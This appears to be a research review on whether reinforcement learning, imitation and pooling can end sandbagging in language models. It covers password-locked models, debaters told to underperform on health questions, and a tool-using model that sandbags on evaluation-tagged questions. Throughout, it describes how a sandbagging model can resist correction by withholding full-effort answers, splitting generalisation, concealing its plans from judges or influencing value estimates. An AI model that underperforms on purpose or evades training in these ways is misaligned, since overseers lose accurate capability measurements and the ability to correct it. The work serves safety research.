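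For the fixed-rule model, larger groups help only if some departures are full-effort samples. If all the departures are guesses, larger groups produce more contrasts, but the contrasts still cancel. If one departure in ten were a full-effort sample, the full-effort rate would be 2 per cent, and the chance that a group contains at least one would rise from 8 per cent in groups of four to 15 per cent in groups of eight. The run that broke after a long flat period would fit such a low rate, since the feedback loop starts slowly and then speeds up. But this is only one run, and the model might instead have started to learn the answers to individual questions.

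Slow learning is a less likely explanation for the flat curves here than in the coding experiments. The learning rate was 30 times that of the KernelBench runs and 150 times the standard setting for BigCodeBench. Learning rates are not exactly comparable across training set-ups, but the wrong-answer model recovered under the same settings.

### Graded and all-or-nothing rewards

Jang and colleagues argue that sandbagging is harder to sustain when the reward is graded, such as the share of tests a program passes. A model can easily make all its programs fail, but it has much more trouble making them all pass the same number of tests. Any difference in that number gives the algorithm something to reinforce.

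Suppose a problem has five tests and a spoiled program has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing each one. If only a program that passes every test earns a reward, all eight programs in a spoiled group receive the same reward 99.7 per cent of the time. If the reward is the share of tests passed, that happens in only about one group in 1,000. Training then gradually favours less damaged programs, which may lead to full effort by the kind of ladder described earlier.

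Finer grading helps mainly by comparing spoiled programs with one another, and a full-effort sample gains little from it. Suppose that a full-effort sample passes all five tests half the time and averages 30 per cent of them otherwise, which roughly matches the original model's results on BigCodeBench. Under all-or-nothing grading, a lone full-effort sample in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65 when it passes every test and 0 when it does not, or about 1.3 on average. With graded rewards, its advantage is roughly 2.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, or about 1.4 on average.

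The experiments only weakly support the claim about graded rewards. Jang and colleagues list KernelBench among the tasks with graded rewards, but its reward was close to all-or-nothing. A correct kernel earned 1 point, running without errors earned 0.05, and compiling earned 0.01. The two small terms also favoured kernels that ran but gave wrong results, which the underperforming model had learned to write. When a group has no correct kernel, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even these small differences in reward into full-sized advantages.

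The two versions of the study also disagree about KernelBench. Braun and colleagues found it "even easier" to resist training there than on WMDP-Bio, because a model is unlikely to write a correct kernel by accident. Jang and colleagues later said that training was harder to resist on KernelBench and BigCodeBench than on multiple-choice questions. Open-ended tasks may make resistance easier because accidental success is rarer, while graded rewards may make it harder because training can reinforce partial success. Comparing the benchmarks cannot separate these effects, because they also differed in learning rate and in how the models had learned to fail. A clean test would train the same model on the same problems with a graded reward and with a pass/fail reward.

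Grading can also reward the wrong behavior. In another experiment on WMDP-Bio, Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a simulated web search tool and fine-tuned it to search for vague, unhelpful terms when a question carried an evaluation tag. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and, with less weight, tool use. The model searched more often on tagged questions, but its accuracy on them fell, while its accuracy on untagged questions rose.

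The bonus for searching may explain part of this. If all eight answers to a tagged question are wrong, their rewards may differ only because some samples used the search tool more. GRPO then reinforces searching, even though searches for vague terms do not help the model answer. A full-effort sample would still earn more if one appeared, but without one, the finer reward encourages the model to search more while still underperforming. Jang and colleagues do not report how much each part of the reward contributed to the update, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

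### Noisy graders

Brown and colleagues point out that noise in the reward can hide a departure from sandbagging. If a judge misgrades 20 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of incorrect ones, the average reward gap between the two falls from 1 to 0.6. The misgrading also gives unequal rewards to 59 per cent of groups of four incorrect answers, although all four answers deserve the same reward. The resulting updates cancel on average, but each one moves the policy in an arbitrary direction. A developer who counted only groups with unequal rewards would think that training had plenty of useful signal.

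Automatic tests avoid most of this noise, but they often give only a pass or fail. Brown and colleagues say it is unclear which consideration matters more.

A sample that departs from the model's usual sandbagging can also earn less than the samples it is compared with. If a model tries to pass off a wrong answer but reveals its plan, a judge may penalise it for the clumsy deception. Samples that hid the plan better then have a higher advantage, so training reinforces concealment. The penalised sample is not a full-effort one, and training against it can make the sandbagging more effective. Brown and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that every penalty for a failed attempt makes the model less likely to underperform.

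If a model can get full marks by exploiting its grader while withholding good work, a full-effort sample has no advantage, however often it appears.

### GRPO and PPO

The fixed rule shows how GRPO could be easier to resist than PPO, as Jang and colleagues suspect. Suppose PPO's value function does not distinguish the questions the rule gets right from those it gets wrong, so it predicts a reward of 0.25 for every question. Each sample that picks the shortest option then has an advantage of −0.25 when that option is wrong and +0.75 when it is right, even if all the samples for that question agree. GRPO would give all the samples an advantage of 0 when they agree.

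On a multiple-choice question, the negative advantages could be useful because the probability taken from the shortest option can go to only three others, one of which is correct. With a long program, most of it would go to other bad programs. But PPO would not necessarily weaken the general habit of picking the shortest option. That rule is right on a quarter of the questions and wrong on the rest, so the updates to the habit cancel on average: $0.25 \times 0.75 - 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0$. The model would have to learn from individual questions, and the updates would shrink as the value function learned to predict which questions the rule gets right.

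Brown and colleagues also give reasons to expect the opposite result. When a group contains both full-effort and sandbagged samples, GRPO compares them directly on the same prompt, while PPO compares the full-effort sample with a value function's prediction, which may be wrong. They also suggest that a sufficiently capable model might influence these predictions, giving it another way to resist training. However, a good value function could identify which step of a long task raised the expected reward, whereas GRPO gives every token in a sample the same advantage.

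Experiments have not yet settled which effect is larger. Jang and colleagues' 2026 conference slides list experiments with PPO and Dr. GRPO as future work.

### Labelling departures by effort

Researchers could settle the question most directly by labeling each departure as a guess or a full-effort sample and recording its advantage. Jang and colleagues have released their models and code, so other researchers could do this without building new model organisms.

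For the fixed-rule model, a first estimate of the full-effort share of departures would need only the answers to questions on which the shortest option is wrong. On these questions, a departure that picks one of the other three options at random is right 33 per cent of the time. If full effort has an accuracy of 70 per cent and its mistakes are spread evenly, a full-effort departure is right about 78 per cent of the time. If 42 per cent of the observed departures were right, about a fifth of them would be full-effort samples. Eight samples per question would yield about 1,500 usable departures, enough to detect a full-effort share of roughly 5 or 6 per cent if the samples are approximately independent.

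The same samples would show whether the 80 per cent reliability applies to samples or to questions. An experimenter could then check the labels against the written reasoning. To rule out that the model has lost the knowledge, the experimenter could train a copy of it on correct answers to some of the questions and test it on the rest.

The next step would be to repeat the GRPO training and track the average advantage of each type of departure. If nearly all departures were guesses with an average advantage near zero, the curve would be flat for lack of full-effort samples, and making the model depart from its rule more often would not help. If full-effort samples were common but usually in tied groups, larger groups or finer grading should help. If they were common and had clearly positive advantages while accuracy stayed flat, the problem would be how the updates changed the model, and neither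 a higher full-effort rate nor a better grader would reliably fix it.

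## Whether reinforcing one good sample ends sandbagging on other tasks

After training corrects a model on one task, the model may still sandbag on every task where no full-effort sample occurred. The argument that a few such samples are enough to end sandbagging therefore depends on each correction spreading to other tasks. In the experiments so far, correction spread widely when a model had one general habit of answering badly, but hardly at all when it had a rule for underperforming on a particular topic or in response to a particular cue.

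### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model when it did not. Their coding model, for example, wrote good programs with the password and otherwise imitated Pythia-1B, which has a seventh as many parameters. They had first trained the weak model to copy the strong one so that it would at least attempt the task. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

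In two of their methods, the researchers trained the locked model on its own graded samples. In *expert iteration*, the model attempted 640 problems per round and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers. They ran 50 rounds, using 32,000 samples in total. In the other method, the model answered each of 1,100 problems twice per round, and the researchers trained it to prefer the better answer. They ran 12 rounds, using 26,400 samples. They also tried PPO but had difficulty getting it to work.

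Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and on explaining bugs in programs. They did worse on competition mathematics, where Pythia-1B is so weak that a model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens instead, reinforcement learning failed because there were no correct solutions to reinforce, as the avoidance argument predicts.

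Ryan Greenblatt, who led the study, later wrote in his Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning had been reasonably but not extremely sample-efficient. He therefore counts the study as some evidence against a rapid cascade. If each rewarded success had weakened a general tendency to underperform, a few rounds with dozens of successes each should have been enough to remove it. The locks were not hard to break, since a single good demonstration from outside often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers.

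However, the successes that reinforcement learning found may not have been full-effort samples. Pythia-1B solves some easy problems, so a model that imitates it perfectly will solve them too. The model is still underperforming as intended when it does this, and rewarding it mainly reinforces the weak model's better answers. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly describe the recovery as a gradual improvement from a few lucky weak answers. The slow recovery is therefore poor evidence about what one real full-effort sample would do.

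Another test bears more directly on the cascade. The team trained locked models on answers from a model of middling ability, such as Llama 7B. If this training had weakened a general tendency to hold back, the locked model should have briefly scored above its final level before it learned to copy the middling model's mistakes. The team found this overshoot only on mathematics with Llama 7B, and it was small. It was even smaller when the locked model had already learned to imitate the middling model in response to another password. The models mostly learned to perform at the level of the answers they were trained on.

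Brief training on middling answers might still have made excellent answers more likely without raising the average score much. The team tested this by running reinforcement learning afterward. The 2024 paper calls the brief training very helpful, but in later notes Greenblatt described the results as inconclusive but suggestive of an improvement.

### Transfer between subjects

The password study's best evidence that a reduction in sandbagging can spread to other tasks comes from training on demonstrations. The demonstrations came from outside the model, but training on one raises its log-probability in much the same way as rewarding a sample does. The results are therefore also relevant to how much reinforcing one sample might reduce sandbagging on other tasks.

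Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 good answers from one subject and tested them on others. In mathematics, training on one branch or one level of difficulty restored performance on the rest. When a model had been locked on both coding and mathematics, training on demonstrations from only one restored performance on both. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, transfer was usually good but varied by subject.

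The researchers then gave each subject its own password, which should have encouraged the models to learn separate rules. Transfer was roughly as strong as before. The researchers suggest that correct answers in general remained more salient to the models than, say, correct answers in biology. But these models were less well locked than the others, scoring higher without the password and lower with it, so their rules may never have been fully separate.

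Locking also spread to subjects outside the locking data. When the team left one subject out, the model still underperformed on it, and unlocking it took about as many demonstrations as usual. The models had apparently learned something close to "answer like the weak model unless there is a password", largely regardless of subject.

On two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the *weak* model's answers also raised the score slightly, so part of the recovery may not have depended on good answers. Any change to the weights may damage a lock of this kind. The effect was too small to explain most of the recovery, but because of it, a rise in performance after training does not prove that the model has learned to try.

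A model that imitates a weaker one differs from a model that deliberately avoids good answers in several ways that make correction easier:

- It still produces some correct answers, because the weaker model does. A deliberate avoider could leave out even the easy ones.
- Its hidden skill may be unusually close to the surface, because the researchers had specially trained the strong behaviour on the same task.
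- It has no reason to protect one topic more than another. A model that understands why it is holding back could give way on one task and continue on the next.

Greenblatt thinks the models probably did not understand that they were sandbagging, and he notes that they were not coherently misaligned. He treats them as a possible analogy for intentional sandbagging.

### One training run, two contexts

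In the tool-use experiment by Jang and colleagues, a model had learned to search for vague terms when a biology question carried an evaluation tag. A single training run then made it more accurate on untagged questions and less accurate on tagged ones, even though a correct answer earned the same reward on both. The original model, trained in the same way, improved on both. The pattern also appeared on a separate set of virology questions.

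The two contexts had the same subject and weights and differed only by a short tag. If learning to search well on untagged questions had weakened a general tendency to underperform, accuracy on tagged questions should have risen too.

A shortage of correct answers probably does not explain the decline. Jang and colleagues report that the locked model answered 80 per cent of tagged questions correctly, and 98 per cent after they repaired it with good examples, so training must have had many correct answers to reward. But a correct answer after a vague search is not a full-effort sample. In one published transcript, the model searches for generic terms three times and then picks an answer from the wording of the question. If such an answer is right, GRPO reinforces the useless searches along with it. The bonus for searching also reinforces them. Neither would teach the model to use the tool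 properly on tagged questions.

This is one model organism, and its creators taught it to distinguish the two contexts. It shows that such a divided policy can survive training, which Greenblatt had thought might be difficult. It doesn't show how easily a model would develop such a policy without being taught it.

### Debaters told to sandbag on one topic

Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied transfer between topics in AI debate, a proposed method for supervising models on questions that people cannot easily check. Two models argue about the answer to a question, a judge picks the winner, and the result determines the reward. Proponents hope that exposing false claims will be a good way to win.

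Their main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and questions from MMLU. They first fine-tuned the model to argue convincingly for wrong answers on every subject. During reinforcement learning, two debaters with the same weights discussed each question. The proposer stated and defended an answer, and the critic attacked it and gave its own. The prompt told both to sandbag on health and medical questions by always choosing option A, and to answer all other questions normally. The judge was either an automatic check against the correct answer or another Qwen3 model.

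Training lasted 256 steps of 128 debates each, or 32,768 in total. About 14 per cent of these, roughly 4,600, were on health. The researchers used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with a separate baseline for each role. Every five steps, they tested the debaters on new questions, half of them on health.

The proposer's accuracy on other topics rose towards the original model's level. Its accuracy on health rose much more slowly, and longer debates slowed it further. At first sight, the debaters seemed to have protected their sandbagging on health from training.

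The debaters were bad at sandbagging. They often gave away their reasons for choosing a wrong answer, and the judges penalised them for it. Choosing option A on health questions was more strongly associated with a penalty than choosing other wrong answers. The debaters also followed the sandbagging instruction less often as training went on. Brown and colleagues considered whether the proposer and critic were colluding, but the two agreed less on health questions than on others.

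They then varied the share of health questions in training and repeated the runs with and without the instruction to sandbag. The table shows how accuracy changed.

| Health questions in training | With the instruction to sandbag on health | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| About 14% | Health recovers much more slowly than other topics | Both recover quickly |
| 50% | Both recover at about the same rate | Both recover quickly |
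| None | Health barely improves | Health improves almost as much as other topics |

The results with the instruction are averages over 12 runs for each mix, and those without it are averages over six. In the bottom row, without the instruction, training on other topics almost fully repaired the model on health questions it had never seen in training, but the same training hardly helped when the instruction was present.

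Brown and colleagues call this *generalisation splitting*: improvement stops transferring between the topics on which a model is told to sandbag and the rest. Performance on health recovered slowly in the original runs because training included few health questions and training on other questions barely improved it. With equal numbers of questions, the gap disappeared even though the debaters were still told to sandbag on health. Their attempts to sandbag had kept corrections on other topics from carrying over to health, but training on health questions still corrected them.

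Comparing accuracy after equal numbers of health debates would further test this explanation. If nothing transferred and learning depended only on the number of debates on a topic, health accuracy should be the same after all 256 steps at 14 per cent as after about 72 steps at 50 per cent, since each comes to roughly 4,600 health debates. A large difference would suggest that some improvement still transferred or that the mix affected learning in another way.

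The researchers suggest that what the debaters learned on other topics did not apply to health questions because they began their health answers by reasoning about how to sandbag. The rest of each answer then followed text unlike any in the other debates. Having the debaters write a haiku before answering also changed the text, but what they learned on other topics still applied. Brown and colleagues suspect that the added step has to matter to the answer to have this effect, though they have not defined this precisely and say another explanation may be better.

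This account may also explain why correction spread so easily to other tasks in the password-locked models, which had learned to copy weak answers rather than to plan to fail. In Jang and colleagues' tool-use experiment, by contrast, the training data had taught the model to reason about the evaluation tag before it searched.

Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The prompt told the debaters to answer normally on other topics, so they could improve on those topics when rewarded and still follow the instruction about health. The instruction also appeared in every debate, whereas a model that sandbags without being told to must store the rule in its weights, where training could change it. Brown and colleagues raise the related possibility that training on other topics does improve health answers but the instruction hides the improvement. Testing the trained debaters on health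 without the instruction would test this.

### A rule stored in the weights

In their other experiment, Brown and colleagues trained the rule into a model's weights. A fixed model answered MMLU questions and lied on half of them, and a critic based on Llama-3.1-8B had to agree or disagree with each answer. Supervised fine-tuning had taught the critic to defer to the other model on health questions only. The researchers used only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly. The fine-tuned critic caught 8 per cent of the lies about health, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama-3.1-8B.

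They then trained the critic with a variant of GRPO that makes wrong verdicts less likely even when every sample in the group is wrong. With only two possible verdicts, this makes the right one more likely, so tied groups could not prevent the critic from learning.

Recovery was still slow, even though the critic's starting rate of 8 per cent was far above the rates that the avoidance argument needs. With a perfect judge, the critic was catching about 74 per cent of the health lies after 6,380 steps and was still improving. A critic that had never learned to defer had levelled off near 90 per cent much earlier.

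Weaker judges made recovery slower. When the critic accepted a lie about health, a judge of strength $c$ penalised it with probability $c$ and otherwise rewarded it, so rejecting the lie earned $c$ more on average. Brown and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, and the gap between the two critics grew as $c$ fell. Lowering $c$ shrinks the average advantage of rejecting a lie but also changes the noise in the reward, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Two language models used as judges worked about as well as artificial judges that caught as many lies, or slightly worse. Any shortfall may be because a real judge tends to miss the same lies every time, so there is a stable set of questions on which the critic can safely defer.

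The same run also rewarded the critic for catching lies on other subjects, which evidently did not quickly remove its deference on health. But the critic was already competent on those subjects, so it may have had little improvement to transfer. The experiment is stronger evidence that a narrow rule can be slow to correct than that correction fails to spread to other subjects.

### Both arguments on the five-stage account

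To find the cause of the debate result, Brown and colleagues checked each of their five stages in turn.

| Stage | How sandbagging survives if the stage fails | Debates on health |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Training never includes the tasks on which the model sandbags | About 14% of debates were on health |
| Departure | The model never breaks its rule | Debaters often failed to sandbag convincingly |
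| Reward | Departures earn no more than sandbagging | Judges penalised the sandbagged answers |
| Update | The difference in reward does not change the policy | Debaters followed the instruction less over time |
| Generalisation | The change stays with the prompts that produced it | Training on other topics barely helped |

The argument that full-effort samples can be kept from occurring needs only the departure stage to fail.

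The argument that a few full-effort samples are enough to end sandbagging holds only if all five stages work. Its mathematics covers the reward and update stages. It assumes that full-effort samples are frequent enough for some to appear in training, and it relies on generalisation for tasks where none appear.

Training more on the tasks where a model sandbags can partly make up for poor generalisation. If a developer trains on every such task, corrections don't need to spread from one task to another, but the model must depart from sandbagging often enough on each. Raising the share of health questions to 50 per cent worked in this way. But Brown and colleagues knew which topic their debaters were sandbagging on. A developer who doesn't know this could train for a long time on the wrong tasks and see good progress throughout.

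The account also applies to sandbagging that isn't strategic. A behaviour can survive training because the training data leave out a topic or because the grader is poor, so its survival is not evidence that the model is deliberately resisting.

### One general decision or many local ones

If a model makes one general decision to underperform, training on some tasks should raise its full-effort rate on others, and the mix of training tasks should matter little. This happened with the debaters without the topic instruction, which had one general habit of arguing for wrong answers. Training on other subjects almost completely removed that habit on health. This is the clearest case so far of reinforcement learning correcting underperformance on a subject that was not in training. But the training took up to 32,768 debates, so the result does not show that a handful of samples would be enough.

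If the model sets its effort separately for each task or cue, its full-effort rate should rise only on the tasks or cues sampled in training, at a speed that depends on the number of samples. The debaters with the instruction and the tool-use model fit this description. GPT-6 Astra may be another example, given the gap between its work on safety and capabilities tasks, though nobody is known to have deliberately trained it to treat the two kinds of task differently.

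A model could also have one general goal, such as hiding all its dangerous abilities, but follow many local rules that it works out separately for each question. Correcting its answers on virology might then leave both the goal and its plan for chemistry intact. Brown and colleagues expect sandbagging to be easier to remove everywhere when a model has a single objective and a single strategy, because one update can then damage both. A model that uses different strategies for different reasons may lose one and keep the rest.

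To sandbag only on certain tasks, a model has to recognise which tasks those are. An evaluation tag is unmistakable and health questions are fairly easy to identify, but "research that could help people control AI" is much vaguer. A model with a vague rule will sometimes give full effort on a task its rule covers, and reinforcing these borderline samples may be especially likely to reduce sandbagging on other tasks. In the existing experiments, researchers chose sharp boundaries, so the results probably make local sandbagging look more stable than it would be in a model that had to set its own.

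### Measuring transfer on tasks left out of training

The most direct test would be to train a sandbagging model on a few full-effort samples from one task and measure the full-effort rate $p$ on tasks left out of training. Greenblatt proposed a similar experiment in his Redwood Research notes, using a model that understands its situation and reliably avoids a certain type of action. The password study did not use such a model, and the debate experiments measured average accuracy after thousands of debates instead of $p$ after a few samples.

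Accuracy would be too coarse a measure because it hardly changes while $p$ is very small. For a model organism with an honest setting, an experimenter could instead estimate $p$ from the probabilities of full-effort answers, as described earlier.

A useful measure of transfer would be the *transfer ratio* $r$, which is the rise in the log-odds of full effort on an untrained task divided by the rise on the trained one. Raising the probability of full effort on the trained task from 1 to 99 per cent adds about 9.2 to its log-odds, which multiplies the odds on the untrained task by $e^{9.2r}$. The table shows the effect on an untrained task where the probability of full effort starts at one in a million.

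| Transfer ratio | Full-effort rate on the untrained task afterwards | Expected full-effort samples in 128,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 13 |
| 0.34 | 1 in 44,000 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 400,000 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 910,000 | 0.14 |

An expected count of three good samples gives a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one. So in this example, correcting one task would probably start the feedback loop on another if the ratio were above roughly a third. A lower ratio might be enough if the model leaked on several tasks and their effects added up.

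The experiment would need a comparison group trained for the same number of steps on the model's ordinary sandbagged answers, because the password study found that training on even poor answers can partly unlock a password-locked model. It would also need untrained tasks at different distances from the trained one, such as another virology question, a chemistry question and a programming problem. If $r$ were high for all three, a few corrections could end sandbagging on tasks the developer never thought to include. If $r$ were high only for the virology question, the developer would need full-effort samples in each subject.

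## What happens when good samples are supplied from outside the model

If sandbagging persists under reinforcement learning only because the model produces no full-effort samples, training the model on good samples from elsewhere should end the sandbagging. Developers can do this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given examples, even ones it was very unlikely to write itself. In most experiments so far, SFT on good examples quickly restored a sandbagging model's performance, even where reinforcement learning had failed.

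The one-weight policy from earlier sections shows why imitation can be so much faster. Imitating a good answer raises the log-odds of full effort in proportion to $1-p$, without the extra factor of $p$ that slows reinforcement learning. As with Davis and Recht's method of training only on correct answers, the policy needs about 15 units to escape from a starting rate of one in a million, but here it doesn't have to produce a correct answer first. If full effort were a thousand times rarer, escape would take only seven more units.

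This calculation assumes that a demonstration is interchangeable with one of the model's own good answers. But a real demonstration is a specific text by another author, and training the model to imitate it ends the sandbagging only if doing so also makes the model's own good answers more likely.

### Ten verified examples

In 2026, Ryd and colleagues, from the research programme MATS, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic, compared the two kinds of training on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, using Olympiad mathematics, science questions and competition programming. A red team first trained the model to give plausible but deliberately wrong answers when its system prompt told it to. The model did so up to 90 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. The red team knew how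 a blue team would try to recover the lost performance and could prepare the model for it.

The blue team had ten examples with verified answers, so it could reward the model reliably on those problems. Reinforcement learning on them failed because the model never moved far enough from its sandbagging to produce correct answers. Training the model to imitate the ten examples recovered 83 to 99 per cent of its normal performance.

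For everything else, the blue team had to rely on two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B. When these models graded the answers, reinforcement learning alone mostly taught the sandbagger to write more convincing wrong answers, because the graders failed to catch them rather than because good samples were scarce.

Imitation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. The blue team trained the sandbagger to imitate a weak model's answers, then used reinforcement learning on the sandbagger's own answers. This recovered 88 to 99 per cent of its performance, even when Llama 3.1-8B was the supervisor. According to The Decoder, Ryd and colleagues attribute this to imitation breaking the model's fixed habit of answering wrongly, so that it tries some correct answers that reinforcement learning can reward.

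The ten-example comparison comes close to a causal test, since the problems were the same and only imitation supplied the good answers. However, the 90 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the explanation, because it implies that at least one answer in ten was not deliberately wrong. If those answers were spread evenly over the problems, 57 per cent of groups of eight would contain at least one, and reinforcement learning should have had plenty of honest answers to reward. The explanation therefore works only if the honest answers were mostly on certain problems, or were wrong anyway because the problems were hard. The Decoder gives no rates for individual problems.

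Imitation also does more than supply good answers, since Greenblatt and colleagues found in their password study that fine-tuning on even poor answers can partly unlock a model. A cleaner test of whether missing samples are the only obstacle would add one full-effort answer to each group during reinforcement learning, generated by gpt-oss-120b itself without the sandbagging prompt. If missing samples are the only obstacle, and the algorithm does not give the added answers less weight for being improbable, the model should recover about as well as it does through imitation.

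### One demonstration, or a few thousand

Jang and colleagues also tried imitation on models that had resisted reinforcement learning. They trained the BigCodeBench models on high-scoring solutions from Qwen3-4B, a model less than a third of the size. The weakly trained sandbagger recovered after about 80 steps and the strongly trained one after about 100, although reinforcement learning had clearly helped only the first. The extra training in sandbagging had apparently made good answers much rarer without making the skill much harder to restore.

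Their tool-using biology model recovered even faster. The team fine-tuned it on 2,560 transcripts of good tool use, half of them with the evaluation tag that triggered its sandbagging. Ten steps restored its accuracy on tagged questions, and 60 brought it up to the original model's level on a separate set of virology questions. Jang and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, because a developer would often have no complete examples of good work. They expected the result, since they had created the sandbagging by narrow fine-tuning, which more fine-tuning can easily reverse.

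The auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, led by the UK AI Security Institute, shows that one demonstration per task can be enough. In its second phase, the auditors could train the five models they were investigating. For each task, they took one transcript of a Claude model solving a problem that was hard for the model under test. They trained the model under test on this transcript many times and kept the version that scored highest on the task.

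Training on a single demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and one demonstration always raised it above the level that its password unlocked. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The auditors missed Oak's sandbagging during the game because they ran out of time to build training for tasks that require tools. When the researchers later trained Oak on one hacking transcript, its score rose by 35 percentage points, compared with 13 when they used the password.

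Demonstrations can add performance that the model was not hiding. Honest models sometimes improved too, one by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models came close to a perfect score because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. Keeping the best of many versions also favours lucky scores. Even when they could train the models, the auditors classified only two of the five correctly. A jump in performance after a demonstration is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging, even though demonstrations are an effective way to stop sandbagging.

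Whether a demonstration helped usually depended on which task it came from. Training on one task helped Cedar on most of the others, but training on other tasks did not help Oak on the hacking challenges. This fits the earlier contrast between general and local sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on examples of the tasks they want to measure. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals.

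### Honest models that never succeed

A model that truly cannot solve a problem also gives reinforcement learning only failures, and this happens often. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics training set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew eight samples per prompt at each step for 64,000 prompts, and many hard prompts produced no correct sample for long stretches of training. A theorem in *QuestA* (2025) states that a run with about $1/p$ samples in total, where $p$ is the probability of success, has a fixed chance of never updating the model. The earlier formula $e^{-Np}$ puts this chance at 37 per cent when $N = 1/p$.

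Two studies tested remedies on honest models that started with almost no reward.

| Remedy | Searching a graph | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for individual steps | Never succeeded | Not tested |
| Rewarding at least one success among several attempts | Never succeeded | Worse than ordinary training |
| Entropy bonus | Not tested | Solved no more problems |
| Adding easier problems | Succeeded with the right difficulty | Solved fewer hard problems |
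| Giving the opening of a human solution | Not tested | Solved more problems |

The graph results come from *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* The 1.5-billion-parameter model had to write out the path from the centre of a graph to a given endpoint. When the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, no algorithm produced a single success. Every algorithm worked on a smaller graph with three branches of three nodes each, where the model started with a success rate of about 20 per cent.

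Crediting individual steps failed because the algorithms estimated a step's value by continuing from it several times and counting correct answers. If every continuation fails, every step scores zero. The researchers also tried estimating each step's value with a separate model that could solve the large graph. This gave a signal for about half of the steps, but the model in training ended up repeating characters, perhaps because the two models worked too differently. The process reward in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis avoids the problem of failed continuations by checking the step itself.

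Adding graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. A model trained only on these medium-sized graphs could solve about 65 per cent of the large ones. Graphs with only two branches did not help because the model learned to explore two branches and stop. On graphs with paths two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in a list. Mixing in every size also worked, so a developer doesn't need to know the right difficulty beforehand.

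Qu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. A model trained on a mix of 256 hard problems and 256 easier ones made early gains on the hard problems but levelled off below a model trained on hard problems alone. They attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of training to keep improving what already earns reward. The two results are compatible if easier problems help only when they teach a skill the hard ones require.

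Giving the model the opening of a human solution worked better. Qu and colleagues had the model continue from the opening and rewarded correct answers. They also trained it on the same problems without the opening. The model learned to solve more of these problems unaided. The method never trains the model to copy the human text, which they found a poor target for imitation. On standard competition benchmarks, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 48 per cent before training to as much as 58 per cent.

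### What carries over to a sandbagging model

Honest and sandbagging models can produce the same flat reward curve, but only the honest model lacks the skill, which easier problems can teach it in stages. Because a sandbagging model already has the skill, easier problems help only if succeeding at them weakens its sandbagging on other problems. This difference may be why one or ten demonstrations were enough for the sandbagging models, while the honest ones needed sustained training.

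The difference could also make hints less effective. When given the opening of a solution, an honest model tries to use it, but a sandbagging model can follow it for a few lines and then give a wrong answer. Qu and colleagues did not test sandbagging models, so we don't know how often this would happen.

Another difficulty is deciding how much credit to give a hinted success. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) raised a model's average reward on hard mathematics problems from 0.09 with no hint to 0.79 with the longest hint. They point out that training on hinted answers improves the model's behaviour *with* hints, which users will not supply. To correct for this, they multiply each answer's update by the ratio of the answer's probability without the hint to its probability with the hint. If the success rate is $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, this scales successes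 by an average of $p/q$ and failures by an average of $(1-p)/(1-q)$.

For a sandbagging model, this correction could cancel the benefit. In the one-weight policy, the average update from hinted successes and failures together is

$$p(1-q)(1-p) + (1-p)\,q\,p = p(1-p),$$

which is exactly the plain gradient without any hint. Successes would appear often, but at a $p$ of one in a million each would count for almost nothing. The practical algorithm applies the ratio to each token separately, so it would mainly mute the tokens at which the model decides to try. Those are the ones a developer most wants to reinforce.

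Without the correction, hints made models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters perform worse than they did with GRPO alone, whereas the corrected method scored 3.9 percentage points higher than GRPO on average across mathematics benchmarks. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) also warns that relying heavily on reference solutions can teach a model approaches that do not generalise.

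### Pooling, entropy bonuses and weight noise

If nobody can write a good answer, another untrusted model might still produce one. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research propose having several models attempt the same tasks and training all of them on the best attempt. Suppose four models split a run of 128,000 samples equally. Three give full effort once in a billion samples, and the fourth once in 1,000. The fourth will produce about 32 full-effort samples, and all four models will learn from them. Pooling helps only if the models give full effort at different rates.

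To resist pooling, the models would have to coordinate on exactly which behaviours to withhold, and do so again after each correction. Shlegeris and Stastny, also writing for Redwood Research, expect pooling to help most when there are many plausible approaches and each model has arbitrarily settled on one, and much less when every model can identify the action to avoid. Greenblatt listed the effect of pooling as an open question in 2025. The closest evidence is that demonstrations from Qwen3-4B and Claude worked, but neither model was sandbagging on the tasks it demonstrated.

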